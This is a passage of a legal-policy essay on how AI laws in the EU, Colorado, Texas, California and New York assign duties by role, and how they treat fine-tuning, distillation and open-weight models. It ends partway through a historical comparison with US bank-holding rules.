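Some AI laws assign duties according to what a company does with an AI system, such as building it, selling it or using it to make decisions about people, and have no size or compute threshold. Under these laws, a three-person software firm has much the same duties as a multinational that does the same thing. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois also depend on role, because they cover only a person who trains a model.

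The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and Colorado's law on automated decisions both cover hiring software, so one example can illustrate both. Suppose a model maker sells access to a general-purpose language model. A software vendor uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a retailer uses the tool to hire shop staff.

### The hiring tool in the EU

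The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. A vendor that develops a recruitment tool and sells it under its own name is the tool's "provider" and has most of the duties. It must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and make it accurate and possible for people to oversee. Before selling the tool, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it has met these requirements. The amended act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires a provider to keep its documentation for ten years and to correct, withdraw or recall a tool that breaks the rules.

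The retailer is the "deployer". AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, which mostly concern how it uses the tool. The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with real authority, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the tool's role in the decision, according to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator.

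The model maker has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but it is not the provider of the hiring tool. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it must agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for hiring tools until December 2, 2027.

### When an employer becomes a provider

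Under Article 25, the retailer can become a provider in three ways. The simplest is by putting its own name on the vendor's tool. The retailer then takes on the provider's duties, although the two companies can divide those duties differently by contract.

The retailer also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the vendor did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that starts using its hiring tool to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification, so the retailer would need a new conformity assessment.

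Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu. Any of these could change who gets an interview. Whether the retailer becomes a provider depends heavily on which changes the vendor anticipated in its conformity assessment. As Schnurr points out, this gives vendors a strategic choice. A vendor can do more work to assess its tool for a wide range of uses, or assess it narrowly and leave more customers to become providers.

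An employer can also become a provider by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk. Suppose the retailer buys a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, and the personnel department uses it to summarize applications and compare candidates' qualifications but still ranks the candidates by hand. Schnurr, whose paper is part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, finds it unclear whether this makes the retailer a provider. If it does, many employers could owe duties designed for software companies.

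An employer that becomes a provider rarely knows how the tool was built. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the tool can fail, and give access for testing. The July 2026 amendments spelled out these items. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which the maker of a general-purpose assistant can do in its terms. An employer that ignores this restriction must then carry out all of a provider's duties with little of the information it needs.

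### Colorado's two statutes

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 205, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A retailer that used such a system for hiring would have needed a risk-management program and regular impact assessments of the system, though the act exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from both requirements.

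The act never took effect. Businesses had criticized its broad risk-management and assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and legislators had been trying to revise it since 2024. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

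| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; documentation for deployers | Documentation and notice of important updates |
| Deployer | Reasonable care; risk-management program; impact assessments; notices and appeals | Notices; an explanation after an adverse decision; human review on request |
| Size exemption | Some relief for deployers with fewer than 50 employees | None |

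The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with duties to pass on information. The vendor must tell the retailer what the tool is for, where it is known to fail and, as far as the vendor knows, what kinds of data it was trained on. The retailer must notify applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the tool's role in the decision. A rejected applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

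Discrimination remains illegal under older laws. Under the new act, courts divide liability between vendor and retailer in proportion to each one's fault, but the vendor is liable only if the retailer used the tool in a way the vendor intended or agreed to. The act also voids most contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor generally can't use its standard terms to pass the cost of its biased tool to customers. Holland &amp; Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this rule.

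A model maker can easily fall outside the Colorado act. A conversational system is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people and if its usage policy prohibits such decisions. A company also does not count as a developer if it has no actual knowledge that its component is used in a hiring tool.

The definitions also leave a gap when an employer repurposes a tool. If the retailer turns the hiring tool into a promotion tool, the vendor stops being its developer, because an unaffiliated company has changed the tool's intended use. The retailer does not clearly become the developer, because the act excludes a company that develops and uses a system only for its own internal purposes. The retailer would still owe its employees notices and explanations as a deployer, but apparently nobody would owe the retailer any documentation. In the EU, the vendor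 would have to give the retailer that documentation.

### The Texas bill and small users

Critics say role-based laws burden far more companies than frontier laws do. Their usual example is HB 1709, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced in the Texas House in December 2024. The bill would have placed duties on developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems, and required deployers to write impact assessments. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their research spending, criticized the bill.

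Part of the objection to placing the duty on deployers is that it multiplies assessments. If a vendor sells its hiring tool to 2,000 employers, they would have to produce 2,000 assessments instead of the vendor producing one. Most of those employers cannot inspect how the product works, so many of their assessments would probably repeat the vendor's own description.

HB 1709 would have exempted businesses that the federal Small Business Administration classifies as small, which weakens the complaint for corner shops but not for regional hospital groups or mid-sized manufacturers. The Texas legislature did not pass the bill. In 2025 it enacted a narrower law, HB 149, which mainly prohibits deliberate misuse of AI, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. That law requires little of a company that only buys hiring software.

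### Who has "trained" a frontier model

Frontier laws avoid the problem of numerous small users by covering only those who train very large models. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". This wording is clear when one company trains a model on its own computers and sells it, but less clear for other arrangements.

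Suppose a drug company with $20 billion in revenue pays a contractor with $50 million in revenue to train a frontier model. The contractor is a frontier developer because it trained the model. The drug company is one too if "initiated" the training includes causing someone else to do it, but the word may cover only starting a run that is not yet finished. On that narrower reading, the contractor is the only frontier developer, and it is too small for the top tier, so the drug company could release the model without publishing anything. The EU's definition of a provider avoids this doubt because it includes a company that "has" a model developed and puts it on the market under its own name.

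Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights to a model and kept none, the buyer became the "large developer" and took on its duties, as Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes. The amended act has no such clause. It requires a new disclosure filing when a model changes hands, but a buyer that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer. The seller still is one, although it no longer controls the model.

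If two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to training the same model, neither alone exceeds the 10^26 threshold for a frontier developer. Together they have used 1.2 × 10^26, and New York's act probably covers them as a group, since its definition of "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". If each company earns $300 million a year, it is uncertain whether their revenues would be added together, which would put the group in the top tier with $600 million. The act also does not specify which company would have to publish the safety framework.

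New York and California both cover a company that trains a model and keeps it for internal use, because their definitions depend on training. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory introduction extends this to some models that a company uses to provide its services, but a lab that used a model only for its own research would probably be outside the rules. The American approach is better suited to dangers that can arise before anyone outside the company has used the model, such as the model evading its developer's control.

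Many customers reach a model through a cloud company that runs it on its own servers and resells access. The cloud company did not train the model, so it has no duties under New York's act, even though it may be the only company that can see a customer misusing the model or cut that customer off. In the EU, a company that resells a high-risk AI system must check that the system carries the required conformity mark and comes with instructions. But the EU's act defines a "distributor" only in terms of AI systems, so the definition does not cover a company that resells access to a model alone under its maker's name.

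### SB 1047's duties for computing clusters

SB 1047 would also have given duties to the companies that rent out computing power. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed policies to:

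- record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing power
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and check again each time it used that much power
- keep the customer's internet addresses and access times, and store records for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

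Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules. The penalty was up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. These penalties are small compared with the cost of a training run, but operators have little reason to protect a suspicious customer.

These duties would have given the state a source of information other than the developer. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it could notice a developer that had failed to report a very large training run. The power to shut down a customer's resources could also have helped if a model escaped its developer's control while running on rented machines.

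However, the cluster definition missed some large training runs. At 16-bit precision, a cluster needs about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, but a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs only 29,000. The bill did not specify the precision at which to measure capacity, and a lower precision would have brought in smaller clusters. A developer could also have split its training between cloud companies, though moving data between distant sites slows the work. The customer checks would have provided no new information about a developer that owned its data centers.

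SB 53 and the New York act contain no duties for cluster operators, most likely because lawmakers changed their approach after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a very light touch and a focus on transparency. Requiring cloud companies to question their customers and be ready to switch off their machines is not an obvious fit for a law that mainly requires developers to publish information. Removing these duties also meant that one less industry had a reason to oppose the bill.

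### Universities, research and government

Exemptions by role can be broad in theory but matter little in practice. New York exempts academic research, for example, but almost no university could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The amended exemption also covers only universities "in New York state", so a Massachusetts university doing the same research would not be exempt if someone used its model in New York.

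The exemption matters more if a university gives its model to a company. Under the June 2025 text, a company that acquired all the rights would have become the large developer. Under the amended act, the university is exempt for its research and the company has not trained anything, so perhaps neither would have any duties. If they had planned the transfer from the start, the state could argue that they acted in concert.

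The EU exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This phrase is hard to apply because developers often try out unreleased models on public websites where visitors compare chatbots. Schnurr warns that treating all such trials as real-world testing or a market release would burden developers heavily, while exempting too many would weaken the act. New York's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to others mainly for development or evaluation, so a public trial of this kind might not require a transparency report.

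New York's act covers only nongovernmental persons, so a federal laboratory that trained a frontier model would have no duties under it. The EU's AI Act includes public authorities in its definition of a provider, but exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sold the same system to an army and to the public would still have to comply for its public sales.

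### Which places a law reaches

New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It covers a California or Chinese lab that sells access to a New York customer. It does not apply if a lab in San Francisco uses its model only internally, but it might if even one engineer works on the model from Brooklyn.

"Operating" may extend even further. If someone in Buffalo runs a copy of a foreign model, the model is operating in New York even if its developer has never done business there. A court might refuse to impose duties on a developer with so little connection to the state, and New York could hardly collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

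The EU's rules also apply to providers based elsewhere if they put a system or model on the European market. The act covers other companies outside the EU too, if people use their AI systems' output in the EU. For example, a recruitment agency in Chicago that used AI to rank candidates for an employer in Berlin would be covered, even if the software ran only in Illinois.

To make its rules for foreign providers enforceable, the AI Act gives duties to companies that European authorities can reach. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the required documents available for inspection. An importer must verify that the provider has done the conformity assessment, and must not sell the system if it has good reason to think the system breaks the rules. New York's act has no equivalent, so the state must pursue a foreign developer directly.

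### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call that party the "least-cost avoider". This principle offers a way to assign duties among developers, deployers and computing providers, though the answer depends on the type of harm.

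Suppose the hiring tool gives low scores to people who took time off work to raise children. The vendor could find and fix the fault for $200,000. If 1,000 employers each spent $5,000 testing the tool, they would spend $5 million in total and still be unable to repair it. The employers could in principle pay the vendor to make the repair whatever the law required, but 1,000 employers would struggle to organize themselves, and the rejected applicants have no contract with the vendor. It therefore makes sense to give the vendor the duty to find and fix such faults.

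But if a manager at the retailer accepts every ranking without reading the applications, the retailer can correct that with a little training, while the vendor can do almost nothing. The AI Act largely follows this logic in making the vendor responsible for the tool's design and the retailer for its use. Colorado's 2024 act required both to guard against discrimination, so their work might have overlapped.

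For catastrophic risks, the argument mostly favors placing duties on developers. A developer can keep weapons research out of the training data, test the model before releasing it and protect it from theft. A company that only uses the model can do little of this, and during training there is no deployer to regulate. The attacker could prevent a chemical attack most easily, by not carrying it out, but a reporting duty won't deter someone planning mass murder. Legislators therefore have to look for the party who can prevent the harm most easily among those likely to obey the law.

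The argument also supports some duties for cloud companies, which the state frontier laws leave out. Verifying a customer's identity costs very little compared with a large training run, and the company that runs the servers may be able to cut off a dangerous customer faster than the developer can. SB 1047's duties for operators of computing clusters were therefore reasonable, although its definition of a cluster needed work. Those duties could only have supplemented the developer's, because a cloud company usually cannot tell whether the model a customer is training will be dangerous.

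Where the law lets them, companies could also use contracts to move duties to whichever of them can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The EU allows this when a company rebrands a high-risk system. SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers in exchange for access, and Colorado restricts similar clauses. These restrictions may sometimes block a sensible bargain, but without them a powerful vendor could make customers pay for its mistakes, which they cannot prevent.

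The least-cost avoider is hardest to identify when a harm comes from several systems together. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses AI tools from four vendors. One tool scores each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set its threshold for warning nurses that a patient is getting worse. The first vendor then updates its tool to be more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan approved in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the warning tool was tested with the old scores, and it may now miss patients it would have caught. The first vendor may not know who uses its scores, and the second may not know that they have changed. Only the hospital can see both tools, but the AI Act requires it to monitor each according to its vendor's instructions, which may not mention the other.

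## Modified, distilled and open-weight models

Most companies that offer AI products start from a model that someone else trained. They may run it unchanged, fine-tune it, or train a smaller model on its output. A law aimed at developers has to specify whether these companies count as developers, and whether the company that trained the original model stays responsible for what others make from it.

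Suppose a legal software firm downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it on contracts and court decisions with another 10^24, adding half a percent to the model's training compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $1.4 million, compared with $280 million for the original run.

### SB 1047's thresholds for fine-tuning

SB 1047 assigned responsibility according to the amount of fine-tuning. In the California Legislature's final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computation cost more than $10 million. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, used only the compute threshold. A model fine-tuned below the thresholds was a "covered model derivative", and the original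 developer stayed responsible for it.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the fine-tuner is responsible for fine-tunes costing more than $10 million, and the original developer for cheaper ones. But the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would usually have decided the matter, because that much compute costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, a company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have fallen below the threshold, and the original developer would have remained responsible.

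Before training began, the first developer had to write a protocol for testing whether derivatives could pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent such risks. Unlike the duty to be able to shut models down, this duty of care was not limited to copies the developer controlled. A developer that published its weights would therefore have had to anticipate what others might do with up to $42 million of further training.

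The definition of a derivative also had a drafting problem. Its literal wording included fine-tuning below the compute threshold only if it cost more than $10 million, so the legal firm's $1.4 million fine-tune would be neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. The drafters almost certainly meant the compute and cost figures to form a single upper limit. The definition also included any copy "combined with other software", which describes most products.

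SB 53 dropped this approach. It does not make developers liable for what others do downstream, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

### The EU's one-third criterion

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the legal firm, a third would be 6.7 × 10^25 operations, 67 times what it used. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

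The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed compute threshold, a company that trained two models on the same extra data might become a provider of the large one but not the small one.

Because the threshold is a ratio, companies that modify very large models can use a lot of compute without reaching it. A company could add 6 × 10^25 operations to the example model and stay under a third of the original training compute, though that is six times the compute at which the EU presumes that a new model has systemic risk. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a modification had changed the model significantly.

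Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute the original took to train. If a company cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. For the example model, the substitute is a twentieth of the true figure, so if the original developer keeps its compute secret, customers who modify the model can become providers after using much less compute.

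A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks, because the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen them. The original provider keeps its duties for its own model, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

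The one-third criterion applies only to companies other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), all later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, however much training that is.

### Two readings of SB 53

SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", in the text AGORA reproduces. The act doesn't specify whether the preceding model must be the developer's own.

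On an inclusive reading, the legal firm is a frontier developer because fine-tuning the model counts as training it, and the model took 2.01 × 10^26 operations to train in total. The count expressly includes the original training run, regardless of who performed it.

On a narrower reading, the firm is not a frontier developer, because the definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold. The firm used 10^24 operations, 1 percent of the threshold, and another company used the rest. If other companies' compute counted, the definition could have stopped at a person who has trained a frontier model. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

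A supporter of the inclusive reading could answer that those words are needed anyway, to cover a developer that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. They also refer back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original run. A court could adopt either reading, but the narrower one still seems somewhat better, because "the person has used" is an odd way to describe computing that a different company did, and the act's findings indicate that it is meant to spare companies behind the frontier.

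Commentators also disagree about fine-tuning. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the compute used to train the original, and answers that the statute "seems to say yes". *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, concludes from the bill's words about the person that companies fine-tuning someone else's model have no obligations. A reader replied by quoting the rule on counting compute and asking why it would leave out the original training run.

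Law firms have mostly advised clients to check whether they are covered, without choosing an interpretation of the law. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate each model's cumulative compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether New York's law covers them. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gave similar advice to companies that deploy models, before New York amended its act.

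Each reading has an awkward result. Under the inclusive reading, a company that spent $140 fine-tuning the example model, using about 10^20 operations, might become a frontier developer unless a court decided that the change was too small to be material. If the company had revenue above $500 million, it would also need a safety framework. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. The example works only if the Qwen model is above the threshold, and Qwen-2.5 72B took only 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train.

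Under the narrower reading, a company could spend about $126 million adding 9 × 10^25 operations to the open model and have no duties. Curl warns that application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. He proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That test would exclude Airbnb, though someone would have to define "substantial".

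The first developer probably does not have to report on other companies' versions. *More on SB 53* raises the concern that it might, because the act requires a transparency report for a substantially modified model. But a developer must publish that report when it deploys the model, and the first developer does not deploy the legal firm's version. On this narrower reading, nobody has to publish anything about the legal firm's model.

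California officials have not settled the question. The California Department of Technology quotes both definitions on its website without explaining how they fit together. The department can only recommend that the Legislature change the definition, though Curl describes it as able to update the definition itself. New York may decide first, because the New York State Senate adopted the same wording and, as Cooley notes, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. The office's interpretation would not bind California's courts, though it might persuade them.

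The four rules give different results for a company that fine-tunes the example model with its own computing power. The original RAISE Act had no rule on fine-tuning, so it would have covered such a company only after the company itself had spent more than $100 million.

| Rule | Adds 10^24 operations ($1.4 million) | Adds 4 × 10^25 ($56 million) | Adds 1.2 × 10^26 ($168 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
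| SB 1047 | First developer stays responsible | Company becomes a developer | Company becomes a developer |
| EU guidelines | Not a provider | Probably not a provider | Provider |
| Original RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| SB 53 | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Frontier developer |

### How distillation avoids a compute threshold

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of an existing model, while distillation trains a different model, usually a smaller one. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model generates answers to a large set of questions, often with its reasoning, and the developer trains the "student" to reproduce them. Under SB 53, the student's compute total does not appear to include the compute used to train the teacher.

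Distillation takes little compute because the student model learns from a teacher model's successful answers. It skips most of the failed attempts that a model has to produce in reinforcement learning before it finds a good method.

DeepSeek compared two ways of training a smaller model in the January 2025 paper that introduced its reasoning model R1. Its researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it solved 47 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They then fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. This version solved 72.6 percent, close to R1's 79.8 percent.

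Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the student model was trained on each one three times, this fine-tuning would have taken less than 5 × 10^21 operations. Training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24. The student was therefore below the EU's threshold and far below the American one.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used much less data in *s1*. They collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models and fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations and would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the researchers made it reason for longer. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6 percent.

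The student model trailed o1-preview on graduate-level science questions, scoring 59.6 percent to o1-preview's 73.3. The base model may also have already had much of the mathematical knowledge and needed only to learn to reason at length. The two experiments show that distillation can transfer some abilities very cheaply, but neither tested whether it transfers dangerous ones, such as hacking or weapons knowledge.

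The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher model had taken more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and the distilled model's final training run cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have applied at about a twenty-eighth of the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

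The clause would have missed both 2025 examples. Each student cost far too little, and DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took only 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. The clause also required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, which is hard to judge for a model that is strong in mathematics and weaker in science. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model copies given answers, so a developer that used a large model only to grade a small model's attempts might have escaped the clause. Because the teacher had to meet the main definition, a model distilled from another distilled model did not count.

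A company that made only distilled models also had to spend over $100 million in total before the act applied to it. The distillation clause would therefore have mattered mostly for the cheaper versions that large developers make of their own models. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause.

Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher model's compute, since a developer could otherwise train a large teacher and release only a small student. The teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, so it would have to report incidents involving the teacher and, if the company is large enough, publish a framework. But it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student.

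The larger gap is that a company can distill someone else's model and have no duties at all, because it has never trained anything above the threshold itself. Counting the compute used to train the original model would close this gap, but it could also classify a $14 experiment as training a frontier model. The developer of the distilled model may not know how much compute the original took, and may have distilled from several models. According to Ansari, regulators cannot independently check reported compute and have no technical way to tell whether a developer used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

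### Kimi K3.1 Pro and developers abroad

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. In early November it published the weights on the Hugging Face website for anyone to run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 on its index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the best closed models on that index.

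Moonshot AI does not appear to have published the training compute for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can be roughly estimated. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on later training, and K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. The company's 2025 model, K2, used about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters and twice as much data, pretraining took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. To pass the American threshold, the later training would have to use more than four times as much compute as pretraining.

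The EU's rules clearly apply to Moonshot. The European Commission regards uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market, wherever the provider is based. Even if training the model took fewer than 10^25 operations, the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk, and scores this close to the leaders would support that decision. If a provider clearly excludes use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europe would become the provider instead.

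In the United States, coverage depends first on the compute total, which is unknown. If it exceeds 10^26 operations, SB 53 applies on its face, because the act has no express territorial limit. Cooley notes that California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. However, Moonshot's paid service is probably enough of a connection if Californians use it. Moonshot would face fines only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million.

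New York's act would cover a frontier model operating in the state. The act takes effect after the release of K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's first transparency report in New York would probably be for its next model. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would cover any company in "interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

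Collecting a fine or inspecting records in China would be much harder than establishing that the law covers a developer there. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. A company facing that accusation has little reason to disclose how much computing it used. The Commission could restrict the model's availability in Europe, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

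The companies that American and European authorities can reach most easily, such as model repositories and cloud companies, have few duties. The Commission's guidelines treat the company that uploads a model as its provider, rather than the repository that hosts it. The state frontier laws likewise don't cover an American cloud company that runs an unmodified copy of a model for customers.

The dispute over SB 53 matters to an American company that fine-tunes K3.1 Pro only if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the company cannot easily find out. The published files should show how many parameters the model uses for each token, but the company would have to guess how much data and reinforcement learning Moonshot used.

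### Whether to exempt open releases

The EU exempts some open releases from some duties. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license does not have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not need a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because releasing weights reveals little about the data or the policy.

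A model qualifies for the exemption only if its license lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A research-only license does not qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The exemption excludes models with systemic risk, so K3.1 Pro probably cannot qualify whatever its license. The state frontier laws have no exemption for open weights, and SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification.

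Supporters of an exemption argue that open models let universities and small companies do research and build products without a large developer's permission. Outsiders can also examine an open model directly, which makes some documentation unnecessary. A developer cannot monitor how people use published weights or update every copy, so it could not meet a duty to control later use. Making developers responsible for every derivative, as in SB 1047, might have deterred some from publishing their models. Users could then turn to open models from countries where the law has little force.

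The case for covering open releases starts from the same lack of control. A company that sells access to a closed model can add a safeguard or withdraw the model after discovering a danger. Nobody can recall an open model, so testing has to happen before publication if it is to prevent harm. Constantin also reports warnings from safety researchers that safeguards on open models lag behind those on closed ones.

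Moonshot voluntarily took one such precaution by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the earlier K3. The precaution therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and a user could try to restore the lost capability by fine-tuning.

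These arguments concern different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. An exemption makes sense for paperwork that publication makes unnecessary and for duties to control copies that the developer no longer holds. It makes much less sense for the duty to assess a powerful model's risks before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

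## Avoidance and gaps under earlier coverage definitions

The frontier AI laws are too new to show how developers respond to their thresholds. SB 53's main duties have applied for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Banking, labor, securities and platform laws have used similar definitions for longer, and courts, economists and regulators have examined how companies behaved near the boundary of coverage.

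### Banks that gave up one of two functions

The US Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 regulates companies that control a "bank". The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises such a company's whole corporate group, and the company can own few businesses outside finance. In the 1980s, it also could not buy a bank in another state unless that state allowed it. A department store chain that owned a bank would have had to give up either the bank or the stores, so whether it could keep both depended on the Act's definition of "bank".

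Omarova and Tahyar (2011), in *That Which We Call a Bank*, trace three changes that Congress made to the definition.

| Year | What counted as a bank |
|---|---|
| 1956 | Any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company |
| 1966 | An institution that takes deposits its customers have a legal right to withdraw on demand |
| 1970 | An institution that takes such deposits and also makes commercial loans |
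| 1987 | An institution with federal deposit insurance, or one that both takes demand deposits and makes commercial loans, with several exemptions |

The 1970 definition applied only if two conditions were both met. Congress added the second condition with a single Boston trust company in mind, and the Federal Reserve did not object because it saw no reason to regulate that company. Few other companies took advantage of the change over the next ten years.

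In 1980 Gulf and Western, a conglomerate, arranged to buy Fidelity National Bank, which first disposed of all its commercial loans and promised to make no more, according to *Information on Nonbank Banks* (1986), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Federal Reserve concluded that Gulf and Western did not own a bank and could keep its other businesses. Sears, J.C. Penney, Merrill Lynch and the insurer Aetna later acquired "nonbank banks" too. Deposits at Sears's grew from $27 million to $1.05 billion within a year.

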